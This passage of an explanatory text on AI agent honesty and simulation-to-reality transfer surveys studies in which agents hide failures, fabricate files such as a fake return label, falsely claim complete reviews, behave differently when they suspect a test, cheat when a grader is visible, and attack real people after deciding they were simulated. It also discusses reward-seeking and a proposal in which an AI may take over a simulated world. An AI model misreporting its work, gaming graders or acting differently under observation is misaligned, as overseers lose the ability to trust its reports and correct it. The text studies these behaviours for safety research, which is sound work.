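The trading agent was hiding an offence, but agents also give false reports when they have only failed at a task. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file. When the file-reading tool was broken, the models answered without disclosing the problem in an average of 62.5% of cases, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When asked to download and analyse a file that didn't exist, they wrote a fake one and presented it as real in 45% of cases.

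The wording of the request affected how often failures went unreported. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room for "I couldn't open the file". For three of the models, removing this requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures from 88–95% to 48–73%. In another test, explicitly telling the same three models not to guess and to report problems lowered the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%.

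*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks they could complete. The researchers planted defects in collections of files, all small enough for the model to take in at once, and asked 12 models to review the files and explain what the review had covered. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

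| Outcome | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted to leaving files unread missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to read them.

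When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the models more often opened every file, but their reports did not become more honest. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

These figures aren't typical of everyday use, because the researchers made the collections large and complicated after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They also don't establish that the agents were dishonest. Each false claim contradicted the agent's own record, but an agent could make such a claim by mistake if it had lost track of what it had read.

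*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers about real work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had taken all of these steps, but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the developer's request was still unfinished.

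*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *The Illusion of Certainty*) tested nine models under pressure in 477 simulated everyday tasks. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting failures that the agent reported openly. In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another created a text file with the label's filename, sent it and reported success.

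The agent that faked the label received the higher score for task completion. Training on that score would have favoured the false report, much as an unchecked reward for "CORRECT" favours bluffing. Smyth and colleagues suspect that this kind of reward is a common cause of inflated reports, though they didn't test this. They note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete file reviews.

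### A separate reward for confessing

One way to remove the incentive is to give the report its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method with four steps:

1. The model answers a request and receives a reward for the answer, based on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, stated or implied, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
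3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. Training applies each score only to its own output, so admitting a violation can't lower the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making the counts right. The model then wrote in its confession that the sentences didn't have the required lengths.

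OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This seems to be a share of all answers. If so, the model failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if half the answers had broken an instruction, it would have failed to confess about 9% of them.

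The method doesn't need labels recording whether the model really followed its instructions, so the reward model may lack this information too. OpenAI reasons that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces a judge. To test this, the researchers trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate.

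That is encouraging, but the judge's approval still determines the reward, so a model could learn to confess whatever the judge expects. A human-predicting reporter has the same problem. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake that the model hadn't noticed. Honesty training can't fix those cases, because the model isn't aware of anything to admit. Confessions also reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

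The answer and the confession come from the same network, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reviewer in an add-on set of weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reviewer can't change how the main model behaves.

### Learning to admit errors by imitation

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used supervised learning instead of a reward. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, works as follows:

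1. Collect 385 school-level questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one.
2. Turn each question into two short conversations. The model gives the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other.
3. In both, the user asks whether the answer was true. The model says yes after a right answer and no after a wrong one.
4. Fine-tune the model, here GPT-4.1, to reproduce all its replies in these 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

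The researchers then tested the model on something very different. They gave it a hidden objective, such as getting a student's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep this secret. After the task, they asked whether it had a hidden objective. They measured the results with

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of admissions that were correct and R is the share of runs with a hidden objective in which the model admitted it. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted one, so it scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98, and further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task.

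This is a large effect from simple training data, but the hidden objectives came from instructions. A goal learned in training might be harder to uncover, because the model might not be able to describe it. Admitting the objective also meant disobeying the order to keep it secret. When system instructions conflicted with a user's, the fine-tuned model followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the apparent honesty may therefore come from weaker obedience, although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause.

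Another of their experiments separates honesty from truthfulness. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually in the same way. Training it to correctly call its answers false removed most of the effect on hidden objectives. Training it to call them true, which matched its apparent view, restored much of the effect. So the training worked better when the model's reports agreed with what it seemed to believe, even if those reports were false.

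### Supplied errors and the model's own

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to stop the method from also teaching the model to give wrong answers. They replaced the supplied errors with mistakes GPT-4.1 already made, expecting this to do less harm. To find these mistakes, they sampled ten answers to each multiple-choice question and kept the questions the model got right 40% to 80% of the time. One training set used wrong options the model never chose, and the other used its own wrong answers to the same questions.

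| Test | Supplied errors | Own errors | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting wrong answers when told to conceal them, minus false admissions | 48 points | 5 points | about 5 points |
| Errors on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 48% | 11% | 9% |
| Rejecting a wrong answer that the model itself gives | 27% | 47% | not measured |
| Rejecting a wrong answer that the model never gives | 89% | 89% | not measured |

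Training the model on its own errors preserved its accuracy, but the honesty it learned hardly carried over to tests with hidden objectives. The model trained on supplied errors came close to the maximum score for admitting those objectives, while the model trained on its own errors scored much lower.

One possible reason is that the model has information that contradicts a supplied error, so writing the error and then disowning it resembles lying and then confessing. Disowning an error of its own is more like correcting an honest mistake. Revealing a hidden objective is closer to confessing, because the model already has information about what it is admitting. Li and colleagues' experiment with hard questions fits this explanation.

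Chaurasia and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing training on mistakes the model rarely made with training on mistakes it often made. Both worked about equally badly, so the strength of the model's belief in the error doesn't seem to matter much. But the model did sometimes make even the rare mistakes, so the test doesn't rule out that the error has to be one the model would never make.

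After training on its own errors, the model rejected other wrong answers as often as its own, as the last row of the table shows. This is evidence against the explanation that the training had taught it only to reject its own answers.

Supplied errors may also change the model more. Maximum likelihood training penalises a model heavily for giving a training answer almost no probability, so answers that it never gives should produce large updates. Li and colleagues suggest something similar about the admissions. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers without the follow-up question, its accuracy in judging whether an answer was true fell from 99% to 72%. Learning to admit errors then has to reverse that change, which may be why what the model learns generalises further. The available experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the one about lies and confessions.

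A model that gets almost half of such factual questions wrong is of little use as an assistant, but it could still help with audits. Li and colleagues left the working agent unchanged and had a fine-tuned copy answer questions about the agent's transcript as if the transcript were its own. The copy revealed less than an agent that had itself been fine-tuned and was easier to mislead with a cover story. It still did much better than the original GPT-4.1.

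More varied examples may be a better basis for imitation. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried several methods on models that lie. The two best were fine-tuning on general examples of honesty and using prompts that encourage honesty. When Onyame and colleagues used this kind of fine-tuning data, with no trading examples, on their trading teams, persistent deception fell from 62% of runs to 30%.

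### Whether agents lie as people do

In July 2026, two AI safety researchers argued that models misreport their actions without the coherent motive of a person who lies. A model oversells its work, seems embarrassed when the user objects, and then oversells its work again. A person would more often become defensive or invent another lie. On this view, the model has several separate bad habits rather than a general disposition to deceive.

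The pair tested whether training on falsehoods would create such a disposition. They had a Qwen model guess bloggers' genders from their writing, then trained it on its own reasoning from either the cases it got right or the cases it got wrong. Both kinds of training usually had the same effect on unrelated tests, such as questions about topics the Chinese government censors.

They then selected 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong gender. A probe of the model's activations still recovered the right gender for 74% of them. Training the model on these arguments made its answers about censored topics somewhat less honest, but didn't make it lie more under pressure on the MASK benchmark.

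This is evidence against the idea that any training on falsehoods makes a model generally dishonest, but the task was narrow, and the pair acknowledge that other narrow training has made models broadly deceptive. Guessing would be right half the time, so a probe that is right in 74% of cases doesn't show that the model had the right answer in every case. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on plainly false answers made GPT-4.1 worse at reporting whether its answers were true, so the dishonesty did spread, at least to follow-up questions about similar facts.

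The trading agents are a more direct counterexample to the picture of an embarrassed model, because they usually kept up the deception. Before one such reply, a Llama model wrote in its private reasoning, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response." This was a plan to deceive, but it was confined to one conversation, and the scenario supplied both the secret and the pressure. Hobbhahn told the BBC that the original GPT-4 agent wasn't plotting, and called its behaviour "more of an accident".

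In *Trilemma* (2026), an agent representing a user in a discussion about who should take on which task posted a false statement about her experience. In its private reasoning, it immediately recognised that the statement was false, wrote that it needed to fix this, and resolved to be truthful from then on. But it never corrected the message, and another agent later repeated the claim to its own user. The first agent's silence was as misleading as a cover story would have been.

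Misreports could also share the non-human motive of producing whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model from late in an RL run that researchers trained on invented documents, in which its grader valued task completion over honesty while the company's leadership demanded honesty. By the end of this training, the model broke an explicit promise 87% of the time. The rate had been high throughout, so the figure alone doesn't show that the new belief caused the behaviour. But if a model does aim to please its grader, that aim may help explain its overselling, faked files and broken promises alike.

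Guo and colleagues compare their agents to employees who hide failures from a manager. The wording of the reports and the situations that produce them can fairly be called human-like, but the comparison is a poor guide to what an agent will do next. A manager who catches an employee lying will usually trust that person's other reports less, and may expect a sincere apology to lead to better behaviour. An agent's apology is weak evidence that its next report will be accurate, and its record on one kind of task is little help in predicting its record on another. Claude Opus 5, for example, produced no misleading reports in the 472 pressured tasks that the auditor could judge, yet it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 file reviews.

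Checking each claim against the agent's records is more reliable than judging the agent's character. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the records and guidance on the kinds of false claim they had found, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims in the same material, it caught 60%.

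## Carrying behaviour from simulation to reality

A simulator records every step an agent takes, so a developer can check the agent's reports more fully in a simulated depot than in a real one. But good behaviour in the simulated depot is useful only if it continues in a real one. It might not, because real floors, motors, cameras, customers and clerks behave differently from simulated ones. The agent may also recognise the simulation and act differently in it.

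These problems are a physical gap, a social gap and a recognition gap, and fixing one may not fix the others. For instance, a perfect model of the depot's floor would not correct an agent that reports honestly only when it suspects it is being tested.

### Floors, motors and cameras

Suppose the depot assistant is a wheeled robot that has to stop in front of a shelf. On the simulated floor it needs 1 metre to stop, so it learns through RL to brake 1 metre from the shelf. The real floor is dusty, so the robot needs 1.3 metres and hits the shelf.

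The standard remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each attempt, the simulator draws new settings at random, such as the grip of the floor, the weight of the load, the strength of the motors and the brightness of the lights. It doesn't reveal them to the agent. Training then maximises

E[J(π, μ)], averaged over settings μ drawn from a chosen range,

where J(π, μ) is the expected reward of policy π under those settings.

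If the stopping distance varies between 0.8 and 1.4 metres, and a crash is far worse than stopping short, the best simple policy is to brake 1.4 metres away every time. The robot will usually stop too early and have to creep forward. A policy with some memory can do better by braking briefly on the way, measuring how quickly the robot slows, and choosing a braking distance to match. Either way, the developer has to guess a range that includes the stopping distance on the real floor. If the robot needs 1.6 metres there, it may still crash.

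In an early demonstration in 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues trained a policy to push an object to a target with a simulated robot arm, varying the arm's physics during training. The policy then did about as well on a real arm as in simulation, without any training on the real one.

More recent driving simulators, such as GIGAFLOW (2025), also randomise how other road users behave. GIGAFLOW's policy had a low collision rate in scenes built from real recordings, which is good evidence that variety helps a policy cope with unfamiliar traffic. But the scenes were simulated, with real road layouts and no real tyres or cameras, so the result is little evidence of how the policy would handle the physical differences between simulation and reality.

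A developer can also measure the real place and build the simulation to match. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robots will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and RL in simulation afterwards. Vedder thinks the unfinished part is the loop from the real world into a simulator and back. The prediction leaves open how closely the simulator has to match the real world.

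### A new city without local drivers

A simulator can get the floor right and still get the people wrong. Driving conventions, for example, differ between cities. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tried to adapt a driver from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps left, without using any recordings of Singaporean driving. (They are a different group from the one that compared lie-detection techniques.) They suspected that much of the difference between cities is already in the map. Their method, NOMAD, has three steps:

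1. **Clone drivers in the old city.** A network learns by behavioural cloning from 3,200 nine-second scenes recorded in Boston.
2. **Build the new city.** The simulator uses Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density. A simple program places cars on the lanes and gives each one a destination.
3. **Practise there.** A copy of the Boston clone controls every car and trains by self-play for a billion steps. It earns 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original clone, with nearly the same weight as in the June 2026 driving study.

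The researchers then tested the policies in Singapore scenes they had kept out of training. Realism measures how closely the simulated movements match recorded ones.

| Policy tested in simulated Singapore | Realism | Reached its destination |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.615 | 19.5% |
| Clone of Boston drivers | 0.680 | 42.3% |
| Clone of Singapore drivers | 0.701 | 55.5% |
| NOMAD, range of its best versions | 0.757 to 0.770 | 87.3% to 94.3% |
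| Recorded drivers, with rounded movements | 0.806 | 88.3% |

NOMAD did much better than cloning local drivers, though 3,200 scenes is little data for imitation. The last row doesn't mean that NOMAD drives better than people, because the researchers had to convert each recorded movement into one of the simulator's fixed steps to replay it, and this rounding presumably pushed some cars off course.

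When the researchers ran the self-play in Boston instead of Singapore, the policy improved only somewhat in Singapore. Self-play in Singapore without the anchor produced drivers that nearly always arrived but moved less like people.

In one scene from the opposite transfer, from Singapore to Boston, the cloned Singapore driver keeps left, drifts into the oncoming lane and hits another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. After NOMAD's training, all four cars in the scene keep right and reach their destinations. This training didn't need demonstrations from Boston drivers, because the map includes the direction of each lane and the reward penalises head-on collisions.

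But most of NOMAD's gain came from staying on the road. In Singapore, the Boston clone left the road in 36.0% of scenes, compared with 0.9% for NOMAD. Collisions also fell, from 3.9% to 0.7%, but there were few to begin with. So the study's evidence is strongest on road layout, which is arguably closer to the physical gap than to the social one.

The main test also put the same policy in control of every moving car. As with the copies on the narrow road, drivers that share a policy can coordinate through conventions that no local follows. The realism score partly checks for this because it compares their movements with those of real Singaporean drivers, but it doesn't directly assess horns, signals or gestures of courtesy. Wang and colleagues accept that a map captures little of a city's driving culture, and they don't present the policy as ready for real roads.

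A policy trained with access to the Singaporean recordings did only modestly better than NOMAD. This could mean that local demonstrations add little once a policy has trained on the right map, or that the test puts too little weight on getting along with local drivers.

### Simulated customers

A simulation for a conversational assistant needs simulated people, and a convenient way to get them is to have another language model play the customer. But simulated customers may behave differently from real ones. Suppose the depot's assistant finds the right parcel 98% of the time when the customer gives a tracking number and 50% of the time otherwise. If 95% of simulated customers give the number but only 60% of real customers do, the assistant succeeds in 95.6% of simulated conversations and 78.8% of real ones.

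Another problem, besides the lower figure, is that an assistant that practises with well-prepared simulated customers rarely has to ask what the box looks like, so RL does little to teach it to ask. Imitation produced the same fault when the clerk could see the shelf, but here the fault comes from the simulated customer.

A further risk arises if the same model plays both the customer and the assistant. The customer will tend to phrase things in ways that are clear to the assistant, and the assistant may settle on phrases that only another copy of itself interprets correctly. Randomising the customers' moods and manners would help only as far as the developer, or the model, can anticipate what real customers do.

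Using real conversations avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a method in which researchers take conversations from actual use, with identifying details removed, and have different models continue from the same point. Everything the person wrote up to that point is real, but the record can't show how they would have answered a different reply.

For tasks with tools, OpenAI has a separate language model make up the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and the record of the original session. This lets an agent take steps that the original agent didn't. But the made-up responses are sometimes inconsistent, and an agent may detect from this that the environment is artificial.

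### When the agent recognises the simulation

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it may be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

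Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, sees no bad behaviour, and finds that the model said it might be in a test in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect what the model does, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of bad behaviour in the situations tested is below about 0.3%. If it does, only the other 40 runs show how the model acts without suspicion, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Some of those 40 may not count either, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

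The 96% figure means that good test results support a much weaker conclusion than their number suggests, unless the developer has separate evidence that suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the model would behave worse in real use, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and behave as usual.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. One explanation is that training had improved, and the other is that the models were aware of being evaluated. Either would lead to better test scores, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

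Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about the evaluation itself, which OpenAI calls metagaming, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that part of the difference depends on what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that sees a warning as an obstacle in a puzzle may try to get past it.

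Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore rely on such a test to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either one will ignore a warning.

Anthropic researchers have also produced a model whose behaviour depends on this kind of cue. In an August 2026 experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible, so that the training rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on tasks that looked graded. On tasks unrelated to cheating or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

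Grading cues made this model behave worse. It would have passed a safety test that looked like an ordinary conversation and failed the same test with a visible grader. Both results would be correct, but each would describe only one of the settings in which people might use the model.

### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

An agent can also mistake reality for a simulation. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated.

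A simple misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, because it also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation may have been partly a rationalisation, like the "educational purposes" that other models attributed to harmful requests. The researchers saw similar results in models from other developers.

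Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that harms people whenever it decides they aren't real is dangerous if it can't reliably tell whether they are. But when a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety, since the suspicion may be the reason for it.

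### Agents that have never heard of simulations

Developers can try to make tests more realistic, but each generation of models gets better at finding the flaws. OpenAI notes that an environment which seemed real to one generation may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. In 2022 Jake Cannell proposed a more radical solution, which is to raise an AI in a simulated world where nobody has heard of computers. Cannell calls this a "simbox", for simulation sandbox. The plan is roughly as follows:

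1. Build a world containing other intelligent agents, with physics that can't support computing. If a test requires a dangerous technology, give the world a magic device that does the same job.
2. Let a new AI grow up there. Its learning comes mostly from dealing with the other agents, and a few built-in instincts steer it towards caring about what they want.
3. Watch how it treats them, then shut the world down and evaluate the results.
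4. Repeat with new AIs of the same design in more sophisticated worlds.
5. If the design keeps passing, train a final version in the real world and release it.

To save computing power, the simulator works out only those parts of the world that the AI interacts with, as computer games do.

The AI has no concept of a test, so it can't be faking good behaviour for the developers. A largely favourable review, published with a reply from Cannell, points out that it could still be faking it for its neighbours in the simulation. People's altruism is partly a wish to appear good, and an AI that learns altruism in the same way may learn that wish too. In a simple world, it could be hard to tell real altruism from the appearance of it.

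Most of the reviewer's other doubts concern the size of the simulated world. A village of agents might be enough to expose a psychopath, but showing how an AI treats outsiders takes a larger society. Cannell answered that larger populations take almost no extra resources. Cannell estimated that a single high-end graphics chip has roughly the computing power for a human-level mind but far too little memory, so the efficient approach is to train many agents at once that share most of their weights. The reviewer remained sceptical.

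The apparent size of the simulated world creates a dilemma too. In a small world with few resources, an AI might be less ambitious than it would be in ours. In a world that seems vast, it might try to use more resources than the simulator can provide, and the failure could reveal that it is in a simulation.

Even a clear result may be hard to interpret. The reviewer expected a well-designed simbox to show whether an AI helps others or tries to conquer the world. Cannell replied that it might do both, because an AI that cared about others might seize power to stop one that didn't. The real test would be what it did afterwards. This makes the proposal harder to use, since a developer would have to let the AI take over the simulated world before judging it.

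Some decisions can't come up in such a world. The reviewer's example is whether an AI would respect a person's wishes about uploading their mind to a computer, which has no counterpart where computers are impossible. Cannell agreed that this matters and suggested that later worlds might include something similar. But the more a world resembles ours in these respects, the easier it is for an AI to work out that it might be in a simulation.

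So the proposal narrows the recognition gap by widening the other two. An AI raised among simulated villagers and magic devices would face an enormous distribution shift on leaving the simulation, which is why the plan calls for training a new one in the real world. The AI that passed the tests shares only its design with the new one, so the results carry over only if that design produces the same character when it learns from very different experiences.

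Current language models don't fit the plan in any case. They learn from trillions of tokens of human text, including much about computers, simulations and the testing of AI. Removing all of that would make the models much less useful, and developers might still miss some hints.

### What varied training selects for

Domain randomisation rests on the idea that an agent can't depend on a detail that keeps changing. The approach also worked for language models when Lin and colleagues varied the command words in Sokoban and when *Teaching Claude Why* replaced near-copies of a test in the training data with advice on many different dilemmas.

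OpenAI has tried something similar with RL, using realistic conversations that test honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure, in fields such as health, law and engineering. A small amount of RL on these conversations improved results on more than 80% of over 50 separate benchmarks, compared with a model trained with the same amount of computation but without them. The variety of the conversations seems to have helped good behaviour spread well beyond them.

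But varied training favours any behaviour that works everywhere, whether or not it is good. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for how traits spread during RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

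A simple calculation shows why. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour trained with GRPO gains weight in each batch in proportion to

f × A,

where f is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and A is its average advantage over the other attempts in its group.

Suppose each training environment has a trick that works only there, and the model uses it in 10% of attempts. In another 0.1% of attempts in every environment, the model works out what the grader checks and produces that. Both strategies earn the same reward. Suppose also that the model trains on one batch from each environment, and that anything the general strategy gains in one environment carries over to all the others.

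| Number of environments | Gain of each local trick | Gain of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

With 1,000 environments, the general strategy grows ten times as fast as any trick, although it started a hundred times rarer. If it had started ten times rarer than that, it would need ten times as many environments to keep the same advantage. *Physics of RL* reports the same pattern from a more careful toy model. In that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the environments are varied enough, however unlikely it was at the start. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when its initial probability and the variety of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

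The general strategy's advantage depends mostly on the assumption that behaviour learned in one kind of task carries over to others. If a model that learns to think about the grader in coding tasks doesn't also do so in customer service, the strategy loses that advantage. On the other hand, thinking about reward could help a model find better ways to earn it, and the strategy would then improve faster than the table shows.

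The calculation doesn't favour reward-seeking over honesty either, because "look, then report what you found" is just as general. Reward-seeking gets more reward than honesty only where the checker is wrong. So the danger comes from combining varied environments with faulty checkers. Training in a thousand environments with accurate checkers would strengthen both habits, but if those checkers were occasionally wrong, reward-seeking would gain an advantage that no single fault could give it.

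The evidence that RL makes models seek reward is mixed. In the July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, later versions of a model sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its RL training, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but it is evidence against the effect being universal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also considers it far from certain that such motives will arise, partly because some training techniques let well-intentioned behaviour get nearly as much reward as reward-seeking does.

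This is a reason to spend as much effort on making the checkers accurate as on varying the tasks, but it doesn't justify training on uniform tasks.

### What is so, and what the record shows

In the simulated depot, the parcel doesn't exist apart from its stored position, so that record is always true. An assistant that reports the truth and one that reports the record will give the same answers and earn the same reward.

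When two behaviours earn the same reward, RL favours neither. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that such behaviours stay about as common as SFT left them. In a related account, Redwood Research describes the outcome of training as depending on both what is rewarded and how likely each pattern was beforehand. So if 25% of the assistant's reports after SFT come from looking at the shelf, and the rest from reading the position off a screen, the share should stay near 25% during RL.

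In practice, a developer can easily break the tie by accident. Suppose the developer deducts 0.02 for the time it takes to walk to the shelf. In a group of eight attempts, six read the screen and earn 1, and two walk and earn 0.98. The usual form of GRPO divides differences in reward by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.0087, so reading the screen comes out 2.3 standard deviations ahead. With a deduction of only 0.002, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion and the lead is still 2.3. As long as nothing else separates the attempts, even a tiny deduction pushes the assistant steadily towards reading the screen.

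The developer can encourage the opposite behaviour by giving the simulated depot a database that is separate from the parcels' true positions. Simulated clerks sometimes label the wrong boxes or forget to scan parcels, and the screen shows the resulting errors. If the database is wrong about 5% of parcels, reading it scores 0.95 on average, while looking scores 0.98 after the deduction. This applies domain randomisation to the records, and it should produce an assistant that doesn't trust the screen blindly.

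Varying the simulation can't separate "say what is true" from "say what the checker has stored", however, because the checker still uses the true positions. The two rules therefore agree in every simulated depot, whatever the developer varies. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers this case.

A real depot has no perfect record of where its parcels are, so the company will probably check the assistant's reports against its database instead. Suppose the depot holds 1,000 parcels and thieves take five of them without scanning them out. The database still lists all 1,000, but the assistant's cameras show five empty spaces. When asked whether each parcel is in the depot, an honest assistant answers "no" for those five and scores 99.5%. An assistant that learned to match the checker answers "yes" and scores 100%. If the company then continues RL on these scores, it will train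 the honest assistant to stop reporting thefts.

To find out which assistant it has, the company must send someone to check the shelves. If that person picked parcels at random from a large stock with the same rate of theft, they would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding even one that distinguishes the two assistants. They would need to check far fewer if they first compared the camera footage with the database and then checked only the parcels where the two differ.

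## Tests of human-likeness and honesty

The parcel company can check the shelves to find out which of the assistant's reports are true, but this doesn't show whether the assistant searches as a clerk would, or whether a false report was a lie or a mistake. Researchers test accuracy, human-likeness and honesty separately, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Judges who watch or talk

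In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu et al., 2021) applied the idea to movement. Seven people and two kinds of RL agent crossed a large video-game map to reach a target in one of 16 places. Judges watched pairs of recordings and chose the one that looked more human.

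The human players had to end each recording by hand, so their characters stood still for the last one to three seconds. The researchers cut those seconds out because judges could have used them to spot the people without noticing anything about how they moved.

Judges are too slow and expensive to consult about every new version of an agent, so Devlin and colleagues also trained six classifiers to replace them. The classifiers learned from 100 recordings by four of the players, along with recordings of the agents, each labelled with its true source. The other three players supplied 40 recordings for the final test. The best classifiers agreed closely with the judges when comparing a recording of a person with one of an agent. None could reliably rank the agents by how human they seemed, and developers need that ranking to decide whether the latest version is an improvement.

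Agents have since passed this kind of test. In 2023, Stephanie Milani and colleagues built an agent whose movements on video judges could not tell from a person's. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions, the figure was 36%. The network was the same in both cases, so the test measured how well it could play a part when asked. Passing also conflicts with honesty, because a model can't admit to being a model and still be taken for a person.

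### Trained evaluators

In DeepMind's 2020 study *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, pairs of people met in a virtual room full of toys and furniture. One gave an instruction or asked a question about the room, and the other responded. Agents learned from recordings of these sessions, partly by behavioural cloning and partly from a discriminator's reward. People then judged whether the agents had done what was asked, and the researchers trained evaluator models to predict such judgements. The evaluators' ratings agreed well with people's, so the team could rate a new agent without collecting more human judgements.

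An evaluator of this kind is trained only on certain mistakes by certain agents, so a new agent may fail in a way that the training data didn't include. An agent trained to score well with the evaluator may also learn to exploit its errors, as with any other imperfect checker.

In 2022 the same group reported that quick substitute tests often failed to predict how well an agent would do with live people, and proposed a replacement. It replays the start of a real session, gives the agent control when the instruction arrives, and has people mark the recorded result as a success or a failure. This is a better test of whether an agent is useful to people, but it no longer measures how closely the agent resembles them, since an agent can be marked successful even if it completes the task in a way no person would.

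### Statistical realism

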